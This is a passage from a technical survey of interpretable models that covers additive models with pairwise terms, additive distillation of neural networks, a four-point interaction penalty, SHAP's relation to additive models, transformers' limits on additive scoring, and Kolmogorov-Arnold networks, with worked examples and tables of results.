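so its curve is only part of its effect. Van Ness and Udell describe two ways to limit the problem: fit the curves first and freeze them, as their package does, or fit everything together and purify afterwards. Both make the curve carry as much of the effect as it can. Neither makes it the effect for an individual. The purified curve for "both are on" rises by 1/2, which is right on average and wrong for every patient.

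To see what a change in $x_j$ does to someone's logit, a reader has to look up that person's other features in every heatmap that includes $x_j$. Koike's comparison used InterpretML's default setting, which allows five times as many pairs as features. For the 21 features in the diabetes data, that means 105 heatmaps, with each feature in ten of them on average. The heatmaps and curves still add up exactly to the logit, so a reader can check any prediction by hand, but it takes 126 lookups.

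The method for finding which facts settled Patient B's prediction stops working too, because it minimizes each feature's curve separately.

### Contributions that depend on the other features

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, try to keep one plot per feature. Their model gives each feature several curves, called experts, and a gate that looks at all the features decides how to mix them:

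$$F = b + \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x)\,g_{ik}(x_i), \qquad r_{ik}(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k r_{ik}(x) = 1.$$

Here $g_{ik}$ is the $k$-th expert for feature $i$ and $r_{ik}$ is its weight. In the experiments on real data, each feature had four experts. The inner sum is the feature's contribution, a weighted average that always lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs. The model's plot for a feature shows this band.

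In one simulation, $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is $x_1 - \tfrac12 + x_2\sin(4\pi x_1)$ plus noise. The sine waves for the two values of $x_2$ cancel on average, so an ordinary neural additive model learns a nearly straight line for $x_1$, which describes neither group. In the new model, the edges of the band follow the two waves.

A penalty on the spread between experts, with strength $\lambda$, narrows the bands. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity by the share of a contribution's variance that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. On California house prices they got these results:

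| $\lambda$ | Additivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

At $\lambda = 100$ the model is additive and about as accurate as an ordinary neural additive model (error 0.572). At the recommended setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, it has a lower error than four kinds of pairwise model, whose errors range from 0.476 to 0.492. But at that setting, other features account for nearly half the variance of a typical contribution, so where a house falls within each band matters a great deal.

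The paper favors the new model too much when it counts one plot per feature as a complete explanation and contrasts this with the many heatmaps of a pairwise model. The bands don't show which other features move a contribution up or down, and a reader can't calculate a prediction from them without running the gate. Xiong and colleagues can plot the interaction of two features by ignoring the rest of the gate's inputs. For longitude and latitude, this plot shows that locations near the coast raise the predicted price while others at the same longitude may lower it. But a full set of these plots would be as large as a set of heatmaps and would not add up to the logit, because the gate combines all the features at once.

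The bands can also be wider than necessary. Suppose $x_1$ has two experts, $2x_1$ and $-x_1$, and the gate gives the first a weight of 2/3 when $x_2$ is on and 1/3 when it is off. The contribution of $x_1$ is then $x_1x_2$. At $x_1 = 1$ the band runs from −1 to 2, although the contribution is always 0 or 1. The curve for $x_2$ is flat at zero, but the split of the effect between the two features is arbitrary, as it is with correlated features. Swapping their roles would give the same predictions but assign the whole effect to $x_2$, and the penalty would tend to split it equally between them.

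### One peak for each pair

Koike's Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) keeps the heatmaps but makes each one very simple. The logit is a constant plus a small number of components, and each component is a single peak or valley over two features:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = a\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{h_1^2}{\lambda_1} + \frac{h_2^2}{\lambda_2}\right)\right).$$

The height $a$ is negative for a valley. The numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the distances from the center along the two axes of a possibly tilted ellipse. Each $\lambda$ has one value on the positive side of the center and another on the negative side. A component therefore has eight parameters: its height, two coordinates for the center, the angle of the ellipse and four widths. A narrow peak at (1,1) can represent "both are on", and a long ridge from (0,1) to (1,0) can represent "exactly one is on".

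Training also selects the pairs. At first each input of a component is a weighted average of all the features, and the weights gradually concentrate on one. If both inputs end up with the same feature, the component is an ordinary curve.

A model of survival on the *Titanic* needs only three components: a peak for women in first class, a valley for older passengers in third class, and a smaller peak for women traveling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the constant and the three components are −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. They add up to −1.92, which gives a survival probability of 13%. Nearly all of that sum comes from the valley for age and class.

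Koike compared a model with 15 components with EBMs on the six datasets from the earlier comparison:

| Dataset | EBM, curves only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
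| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

BAM cut the error on bicycle rentals by a third compared with curves alone, so a few simple pairs can predict better than many detailed curves when interactions are strong. On four of the other datasets it did slightly worse than the curves, and on diabetes it did no better than straight lines (0.825). The *Titanic* scores are too close to rank, given standard deviations of about 0.04.

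Fifteen heatmaps give this model's exact logit, and each is simple enough to describe in a sentence. The effect of a single feature is harder to see because it has no curve of its own. Sex appears in two of the three *Titanic* components, and each of those mixes its main effect with an interaction. Different sets of peaks may also fit about equally well. Koike trains every model from ten random starting points, keeps the run that fits the training data best, and leaves identifiability to future work. Purifying a trained BAM would give each feature its own curve, but the remaining pair terms would no longer be single peaks.

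## House prices in California: how additive is an ordinary network?

An ordinary neural network can combine its features in any way, but it may combine them only a little. If its score is close to a sum of curves, a reader can plot those curves and read the network almost like an additive model. Researchers have tested how close networks are to additive by training additive models to copy them and by measuring their interactions directly.

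### Training an additive copy

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, copied networks with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs each. They ran each trained network on its training data and fitted an additive model to the network's scores, ignoring the true labels. The copy minimizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(F(x^t) - b - \sum_j f_j(x^t_j)\Bigr)^2,$$

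where $F(x^t)$ is the network's score for row $t$, or its logit if the network is a classifier. They built the curves from cubic splines or from small decision trees, with nearly the same results. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

These are the results for the tree version. The first two datasets use root mean squared error and the others AUC. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the copy's score and the network's.

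| Dataset | Network | Additive copy | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan scores (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Telescope signals (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| Credit risk (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

For the three classifiers, the last column is in logits. The credit network's difference of 0.15 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.16, so the copy describes that network well. For pneumonia the factor is 1.4, and the copy ranks patients as well as the network does. For the telescope data the factor is nearly 6, so the copy can be far off for a single signal.

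The bicycle copy is much less accurate than its network, and the figures suggest that it missed real patterns in the data. If the part it missed were unrelated to the network's own errors, the squared errors would add up to $0.38^2 + 0.92^2 = 0.99$. The copy's actual squared error is close to that, at $0.98^2 = 0.96$. For the loan data, the sum is 6.68 but the actual figure is 5.52, so part of what that copy left out was the network's own error.

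A copy describes the network rather than the data. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia features that experts had divided into ranges, then gave the copy the original continuous values. The copy's curves jumped at the edges of the experts' ranges, even though its inputs did not include those ranges.

### What the copy hides

The copy's curves can also absorb interactions or hide them. Tan and colleagues tested this with an artificial formula whose features were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. They started with a sum of one-feature functions and added three interactions, including $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. The first averages to zero over $x_1$ for every $x_2$, and the copy's curve for $x_2$ did not change. The second averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, and the curve for $x_4$ gained a sharp peak at zero. A reader would miss the first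 interaction and mistake the second for an effect of $x_4$ alone. The difference between the copy and the network rose from 0.08 to 0.35, so reporting it with a plot of the copy's curves would reveal that something is wrong.

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the study, also covers correlated features. The bicycle data include both the temperature and how warm it feels, which have a correlation of 0.988. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals for temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network, a bump appeared in the copy's curves for both features. Adding pairwise terms doesn't prevent this, but it helps with interactions and reduced the copy's error on the bicycle data from 0.98 to 0.60.

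A copy can still be a good starting point for an audit. In the credit data, domain experts expected 16 features to push the score steadily in one direction. In the copy, 15 did, but the curve for months since the most recent account opened rose where it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in the network itself, and the score rose for 70% of applicants. The network did have the fault, but the copy's single rising curve was wrong for many of the other 30%.

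The 2023 version includes a user study with 50 people who knew some machine learning. About a dozen saw five curves from a copy of the bicycle network, and about a dozen others saw a decision tree of similar accuracy. In the curve group, 45% ranked all five features correctly, compared with 0% in the tree group, and 33% found an error in the data, compared with 8%. But only a third of the curve group could work out how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20.

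### Swapping one feature between two houses

A poor copy shows that a network has interactions, but not which features they involve. Di Cecco measures them feature by feature. Take two houses, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and exchange their values of feature $i$. Call the results $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$. The four-point difference is

$$Q_i(x, \tilde x) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde x^{(i)}) + f(\tilde x).$$

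In an additive model, the swap raises one house's score by as much as it lowers the other's, so $Q_i$ is always zero. The function "both are on", which takes two yes-or-no features, failed this same test.

The converse is also true: if $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of points, the function is additive. To prove it, choose any reference point $c$ and write $x_{-i}$ for all the features of $x$ except $i$. Setting $\tilde x = c$ in $Q_i = 0$ and rearranging gives

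$$f(x) - f(c_i, x_{-i}) = f(x_i, c_{-i}) - f(c).$$

The right side depends only on $x_i$, so call it $g_i(x_i)$. Replacing $x_i$ with $c_i$ therefore lowers the score by $g_i(x_i)$, whatever the other features are. Now replace the features one at a time until $x$ has become $c$. Adding up the steps gives

$$f(x) = f(c) + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d),$$

which is a sum of curves. The proof assumes that $f$ has a value for every combination of features, including combinations that no real house has.

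For the product $x_1x_2$, the difference is

$$Q_1 = x_1x_2 - \tilde x_1x_2 - x_1\tilde x_2 + \tilde x_1\tilde x_2 = (x_1 - \tilde x_1)(x_2 - \tilde x_2).$$

With $x = (3, 2)$ and $\tilde x = (1, 1)$, $Q_i$ is $6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$. It is zero whenever the two points have the same value for either feature, so one pair of points is not enough. Di Cecco averages $Q_i^2$ over many random pairs. For the product of two independent, standardized features, this average is $2 \times 2 = 4$, four times the variance of the product. More generally, when features are independent, the average of $Q_i^2$ is four times the variance of all the interactions that involve feature $i$.

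### Why second derivatives miss the interaction

A simpler test is to check the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which are all zero exactly when a smooth function $f$ is additive. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1, so the test correctly identifies the product as non-additive.

The mixed-derivative test fails for ReLU networks. When the features are 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, so it contains an interaction. But the function is flat on one side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and a tilted plane on the other, so its mixed derivative is zero on both sides and does not exist on the line. A program that checked the derivative at random points would miss the interaction. The four-point difference between (1,1) and (0,0) is still 1, because the four points on the function's graph are not all on the same plane.

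The four-point difference can also serve as a penalty during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{squared error} + \lambda \times \text{average of } Q_i^2.$$

At each step, the program shuffles the current batch of houses to form pairs and picks four features at random. This roughly triples the computation needed for training.

### Most of the interaction was unnecessary

Di Cecco tried a range of penalties on the California data, which has eight features for each of 20,433 census areas and prices in units of \$100,000. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units.

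| $\lambda$ | Squared error | Average $Q_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.470 | 0.0001 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, 91% of the interaction disappeared and the squared error rose by only 0.008. The root mean squared error rose from about \$60,900 to \$61,500. Many functions fit these prices about equally well, and ordinary training does not favor the nearly additive ones. A large interaction in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that house prices depend on it.

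The rise to 0.470 probably overstates how much additivity hurts performance. A network of this width that is additive by construction reaches about 0.44, so the strongest penalties also seem to interfere with training.

On the other hand, interactions look especially cheap to remove here because the one-layer network made poor use of them. Networks with two hidden layers of 64 units give a different picture:

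| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.282 |
| Penalized network, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.328 |
| Boosted one-split trees (additive) | 0.338 |
| Sum of one network's curves (additive) | 0.376 |
| Neural additive model | 0.388 |

Here a penalty of 1 lowers accuracy by 0.046, compared with 0.029 in the smaller network. The ordinary network explains about 79% of the variance in prices and the best additive model about 75%. Much of the gap probably comes from the interaction between latitude and longitude. When Di Cecco ran a search for the $\lambda$ that gave the best accuracy, it selected about 0.06 on these data, and much of the additivity was lost. He recommends deciding first how much interaction is acceptable.

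The model called "sum of one network's curves" uses a single ordinary network $g$. It varies one feature at a time, holds the others at their averages $\bar x$, and adds up the changes:

$$F(x) = g(\bar x) + \sum_i \bigl[g(x_i, \bar x_{-i}) - g(\bar x)\bigr].$$

Training adjusts $g$ so that $F$, rather than $g$ itself, fits the prices. With two features, $g(x) - F(x)$ equals the four-point difference between $x$ and $\bar x$.

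Analysts often draw the same one-feature curves for networks trained in the usual way. Di Cecco found that the curves for median income and house age hardly changed as the penalty increased, so these two features could be read separately even in the unpenalized network. The curves for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until $\lambda$ reached about 10, and below that they depended on the values at which the other features were held. An analyst can check whether a feature interacts with others in any network by drawing its curve several times with the other features held at different values. If the feature does not interact, the curves are parallel.

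### Which interactions survive

Because the measure is separate for each feature, Di Cecco could follow it during training. The table shows its values in one run, just before the penalty began and at the end of training.

| Feature | $Q_i^2$ before | $Q_i^2$ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.899 | 0.0007 |
| Longitude | 0.870 | 0.0006 |
| Average bedrooms | 0.662 | 0.0007 |
| Average rooms | 0.592 | 0.0009 |
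| Median income | 0.090 | 0.0008 |
| House age | 0.073 | 0.0005 |
| Population | 0.022 | 0.0003 |
| Average occupancy | 0.011 | 0.0019 |

Average occupancy began with the smallest interaction and ended with the largest. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.05, but it rises to 0.43 without average occupancy. A few census areas have extreme occupancy values, and Di Cecco notes that swaps with such areas can dominate the average.

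Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. With 8 to 13 features per dataset, chance alone could produce much of this spread. The average is more reliable and suggests that an interaction's initial size is a poor guide to whether a penalized network will keep it. FAST doesn't rank pairs by the size of their interaction in a trained network, so this result isn't evidence against it.

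An interaction can also survive without mattering much. If the features were independent, the final value for occupancy would correspond to a typical effect of only about \$2,000 on a price. Latitude and longitude kept almost none of their interaction, although location is where an additive model should lose the most accuracy.

Part of the initial interaction between latitude and longitude may have been unrelated to real houses. Swapping latitudes between a house in San Francisco and one in San Diego puts one of them in the Pacific and the other in the Nevada desert. The network has no training data for either place, so its scores there are arbitrary, and a penalty can flatten them without reducing accuracy.

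The penalty also acts only on rows of the data and their swaps, so a penalized network may still have strong interactions beyond the range of the data. Di Cecco tested only small networks, on datasets with at most 13 features, so the results may not carry over to large models.

### Small medical datasets

On small datasets, an additive model can be more accurate than an ordinary network. Di Cecco compared them on three public medical datasets. The third column gives the range across the models that are additive by construction.

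| Dataset (patients) | Ordinary network | Additive models | Penalized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression (442), squared error | 0.320 | 0.284–0.332 | 0.292 |
| Pima diabetes (768), AUC | 0.812 | 0.837–0.845 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease (303), AUC | 0.895 | 0.905–0.926 | 0.924 |

The paper states that every additive method beat the ordinary network on every dataset. Its table supports this except on diabetes progression, where the boosted trees, with an error of 0.332, did not beat the network. With a few hundred patients, a flexible network can easily learn interactions that are only noise, which an additive model cannot represent.

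The heart disease network probably overfitted in this way. Its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the true outcome, was 0.642, only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving every patient a probability of 50%. The network ranked patients well, so this poor score suggests that many of its probabilities were far too confident. The additive models scored between 0.352 and 0.411. Stopping the ordinary network's training earlier might have closed some of this gap, so these results do not show that additivity is the best remedy for overfitting.

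Additive models also clearly beat the ordinary network on two of Di Cecco's six other datasets. Boosted trees had a squared error of 32.3 on concrete strength, compared with the network's 64.2, and 0.412 on red wine, compared with 0.534. The ordinary network beat the exactly additive models on house prices in California and Boston, and on bicycle rentals.

### What SHAP does with interactions

SHAP gives each feature a share of a prediction whether or not the model is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out what these shares contain. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep one person's values and the others come from random rows of the data. Define

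$$f_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and so on for larger groups. Together with $v(\emptyset)$, these terms add up to the prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg call this breakdown the Shapley-GAM. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\Phi_i = f_i + \frac12\sum_j f_{ij} + \frac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots,$$

so each interaction is split equally among its features. In an additive model every term after the first is zero, which is why SHAP returns the centered contributions, even if the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model with KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation. The values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

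Some versions of SHAP instead draw the absent features from people who resemble the person being explained. These versions recover the shape functions only if the features are independent. Suppose the model's output is $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, this kind of SHAP gives 0.55 to $x_1$ and 0.45 to $x_2$, although the model does not use $x_2$.

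With either version, you can't tell from one person's SHAP values whether the model has interactions. For independent features with mean zero, the models $x_1x_2$ and $\frac12x_1 + \frac12x_2$ both give 0.5 to each feature at (1,1). At (1,−1), the product gives −0.5 to $x_1$, but the sum still gives it 0.5. If you plot one feature's SHAP values for many people, the points form a curve when the model is additive, and vertical scatter around a curve is a sign of interactions.

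The term $f_{ij}$ has the same pattern of signs as the four-point difference. Di Cecco shows that averaging $Q_i$ over the second house gives the sum of the Shapley-GAM interactions that involve feature $i$. The penalty averages the square of $Q_i$, which is larger, but both measures are zero for exactly the same functions. A penalty that makes a network nearly additive therefore makes its SHAP values easier to read, because each one then depends almost entirely on its own feature.

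### Transformers and repeated words

The networks discussed so far take a fixed list of features, but language models take texts of any length, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. An additive model of a text would give each token a weight and add up the weights. Most language models are transformers, and Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simplified transformers cannot represent such a model.

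The proof uses texts that repeat one word. A transformer's attention step computes a weighted average of one vector per token, with weights that add up to 1. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same score. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 must score the two texts 1.5 and 4.5. More layers don't help, because each layer averages identical vectors.

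The proof leaves out the position information that practical transformers add to each token. Leemann and colleagues argue that even with this information, recovering a sum from an average would be too hard for a network of reasonable size. That seems too pessimistic. Models such as BERT usually put a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker alone is enough to avoid the problem. Suppose attention weights all tokens equally and the marker has a weight of zero:

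| Times "perfect" appears | Average weight | Marker's share of the tokens | Average divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1/3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1/4 | 4.5 |

The last column is the sum an additive model needs. Attention can compute both the average and the share, and the later layers only have to approximate a division.

Training may still not find this solution. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with position information, on random texts from a ten-word vocabulary whose labels followed an additive rule. The models' scores for repetitions of "perfect" stayed almost constant as the text grew. SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high for short texts and too low for long ones, but those for an ordinary ReLU network were about right. A random text almost never repeats one word many times, though, so this tests how the models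 extrapolate more than how they treat typical texts.

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative to additive explanations that gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The score is the average of the values, weighted by $e^{s}$. Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1. "Great" alone scores 2, and "the great" scores $(3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.5)/4 = 1.625$. Adding "the" lowers the score even though its own value is positive, and no single additive weight for "the" could express this. When the researchers removed up to ten tokens from real reviews, this method predicted the change in the model's output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, but it only equaled SHAP on a standard test of whether an explanation ranks tokens correctly.

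The problem with repeated words disappears when every input has the same number of tokens, because the sum is then a fixed multiple of the average. *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (2025) constructs a transformer that adds up the coordinates of a vector, with one token for each coordinate. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) proves that a generalized type of transformer can approximate a broad class of continuous functions, including sums of smooth curves. A transformer could therefore be additive on patient records that list the same features for everyone. Neither result shows that training would produce an additive transformer, but the four-point difference could measure how close a trained one is to additive.

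## Networks with several layers of splines

A one-layer KAN is an additive model, so it can't represent interactions. A second layer of splines removes this limit. A reader can still plot every function in the network, because each one takes a single input, but the plots no longer show how a feature affects the logit.

### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. For $d$ features between 0 and 1,

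$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{2d+1}\Phi_q\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\varphi_{qj}(x_j)\right).$$

The inner functions $\varphi_{qj}$ turn the features into $2d+1$ sums, and each outer function $\Phi_q$ transforms one of these sums. For the eight features of the heart formula, this gives 17 sums and 153 functions, compared with eight functions in an additive model.

The theorem guarantees that such functions exist, but they may be impossible to learn or plot. As Liu and colleagues explain, they can be jagged or even fractal, and machine-learning researchers long dismissed the theorem as useless in practice. Liu and colleagues kept the structure and dropped the fixed size. Their KANs can have any number of layers and any number of sums in each, in the hope that most functions in science and daily life have smooth representations. One of their examples has four features:

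$$\exp\bigl(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\bigr).$$

Three layers of smooth curves can exactly represent a function built from squares, then sines, then an exponential, with one layer for each step. Two layers of smooth curves may not be enough.

When a smooth representation exists, splines can approximate it well. Liu and colleagues prove that for cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals divides the bound on the error by 16, however many features there are. The proof doesn't show that training will find this representation.

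Splines in the later layers take hidden sums as inputs, so when one of these splines is plotted, the horizontal axis has no units that a doctor or scientist would recognize. The range of a hidden sum also changes during training, so Liu and colleagues keep moving the knots to cover it.

### Six simple curves for one product

The product of two features shows how little the separate plots can tell a reader. It equals

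$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

A KAN with two hidden sums, $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$, can represent this exactly. Its first layer consists of four straight lines, and its second layer has the parabolas $u^2/4$ and $-v^2/4$. Both lines for $x_1$ have a slope of 1, so a reader might conclude that $x_1$ raises the output. In fact, increasing $x_1$ from 1 to 2 has these effects:

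| $x_2$ | Change in $u^2/4$ | Change in $-v^2/4$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.75 | −2.25 | −3 |

The output rises, stays the same or falls, depending on $x_2$. No single plot gives the effect of $x_1$.

For any network with two layers of splines, the slope of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_q \Phi_q'(u_q)\,\varphi_{qj}'(x_j),$$

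where $u_q$ is the hidden sum that enters $\Phi_q$. A reader can get $\varphi_{qj}'(x_j)$ from a plot of one feature, but $\Phi_q'(u_q)$ depends on all of them. To find the effect of a change, the reader has to fix the other features, compute every hidden sum and follow the change through the second layer.

Some layered networks are easier to read. If every outer function is a straight line, the network is additive. If there is only one hidden sum and its outer function always rises, each inner curve shows the direction of its feature's effect for every patient, but not the size of that effect.

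### Different curves, same network

The inner curves are also far from unique. Turn all the curves that lead into one hidden sum upside down, mirror the outer function, and the output stays the same. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, give the general rule. For any nonzero number $a$, one can replace

$$\varphi_{qj} \to a\,\varphi_{qj}, \qquad \Phi_q(u) \to \Phi_q(u/a)$$

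without changing a single prediction. With $a = 10$, the lines that lead into $u$ in the product example become ten times as steep, and $u^2/4$ becomes $u^2/400$. Centering the curves doesn't prevent this.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove that a network with a single hidden sum is nearly unique if all its curves are continuous, at least two inner curves are not flat, and the outer function always rises or always falls. Any two versions that compute the same function then differ only by constants and a common rescaling. Centering removes the constants, and fixing the combined size of the inner curves leaves only the sign undetermined.

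For several hidden sums, the researchers leave the question open and say that a proof would have to rule out linear relations among the sums. The product shows that this would not be enough. For any nonzero $c$,

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+cx_2)^2 - (x_1-cx_2)^2}{4c}.$$

The lines for $x_2$ are as steep as those for $x_1$ when $c = 1$ and twice as steep when $c = 2$. Rescaling a hidden sum can't turn one version into the other, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor. If both features are positive, another version, $\exp(\log x_1 + \log x_2)$, uses a single hidden sum, and its curve for $x_1$ is a logarithm.

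More data improves a KAN's predictions, but its curves may keep changing shape. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the true function has a smooth KAN representation with a fixed number of hidden sums, the best-fitting KAN approaches it at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of features. For curves with two derivatives, cutting the squared error tenfold takes roughly 18 times as much data. For a general function of eight features with the same smoothness, it would take 1,000 times as much. Even if the true function has such a representation, networks trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 patients could predict progressively better while one of their curves changed from rising to falling and back.

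Rescaling also undermines importance scores based on the size of first-layer curves. Sestak (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers*, trained a KAN with three layers of splines to tell stars, galaxies and quasars apart by their redshift and their brightness in five color bands. Ultraviolet brightness ranked first by curve size, and redshift ranked fourth. SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, ranked redshift first and ultraviolet brightness fifth. Sestak suggests that the two methods capture different aspects of the classification, but the rankings also come from two different networks. In addition, multiplying the curves that feed one hidden sum by ten, and adjusting the next layer to compensate, could change the KAN's ranking without changing its predictions. Applying SHAP to the KAN would avoid both problems.

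Sestak also plots each class's logit against one feature, with the other features held at their averages, and presents these curves as an advantage of the KAN over ordinary networks. But none of the KAN's 468 splines connects a feature directly to a logit, so the curves come from running the whole network, which is just as easy with an ordinary one.

### Why a tumor's logit peaks in the middle

*Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* includes a medical example whose plots are easy to misread. The data describe 569 breast tumors by 30 measurements of their cell nuclei. The KAN has 61 hidden sums, so its first layer alone has 1,830 curves. The paper plots the first-layer response to three features. It also plots the logit for malignancy as each feature changes, with the other 29 held at a reference input's values.

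| Feature | First-layer response | Logit for malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean concave points | V-shaped | Peaks in the middle |
| Worst concave points | Falls | Rises, then levels off |
| Radius error | V-shaped | Rises, then begins to level off |

Concave points are places where the outline of a nucleus curves inward. The mean is the average over all nuclei in an image, and the worst value is the highest among them. Radius error measures how much the size of the nuclei varies.

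Two V-shaped responses lead to different logits, and a falling response leads to a rising logit, so the first-layer plots don't show how the features affect the diagnosis. The paper describes the falling response to worst concave points as consistent with clinical experience, but the direction of that response alone doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the logit, because the second layer can reverse it.

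The peak for mean concave points is surprising, because doctors associate strongly concave outlines with cancer. The paper concludes that the network assigns lower risk to both very smooth and extremely concave outlines. But the plot holds the worst value fixed while the mean rises, and an average can't exceed the highest value, so depending on the reference input, part of the drop may describe tumors that cannot exist. In real tumors the two features tend to rise together, and the logit rises with the worst value. Redrawing the curve with several real patients as reference inputs, and changing both features together, would show whether the network assigns lower risk to very concave tumors.

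The paper selected these three features by the size of their spline coefficients, a score that rescaling can change. Another of its scores, the average absolute slope of the network's output, avoids this problem because it depends only on the function the network computes.

Layers of splines may be unnecessary here. Logistic regression on all 30 features had an average F1 score of 0.949 across the two classes. Boosted trees, which can fit both curves and interactions, reached 0.972.

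### Replacing layered splines with formulas

Replacing each spline with an elementary function, as in the heart formula, gives a much longer formula when the network has several layers. A network with 153 curves would need up to 612 numbers, four for each curve, and the functions would be nested. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues warn in *Symbolic–KAN* (2026) that a deep KAN written out in symbols can be as opaque as an ordinary network.

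Many of the splines don't resemble any elementary function. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measure what they call symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match on the values that reach them. They also propose a network, S2KAN, that learns formulas during training. Each of its curves is a sum of elementary functions, polynomials, waves and a spline. Every term has a gate that training can close, and a penalty on open gates favors short formulas. The penalty is larger for a spline than for a sine because a spline has more parameters.

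The table gives the percentage of curves that one function, or a sum of up to three, matches with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. The last two columns give the whole network's $R^2$ on test data. All figures are medians over 30 training runs.

| Dataset | One function: KAN | One function: S2KAN | Up to three: KAN | Up to three: S2KAN | Accuracy: KAN | Accuracy: S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 14.3 | 33.3 | 59.6 | 91.3 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
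| Concrete strength | 26.2 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Power plant output | 12.8 | 50.0 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor temperature | 3.3 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 65.9 | 0.696 | 0.682 |

In the ordinary KANs, a single elementary function could not describe about three quarters or more of the curves. S2KAN did better with little loss of accuracy, and on the concrete data it used 61 curves instead of 448. The comparison favors S2KAN somewhat, because the test uses many of the same functions that S2KAN learns from. The measure also covers only individual curves, and Bagrow and Bongard point out that a network can still add up to a cumbersome expression when every curve in it is a short formula.

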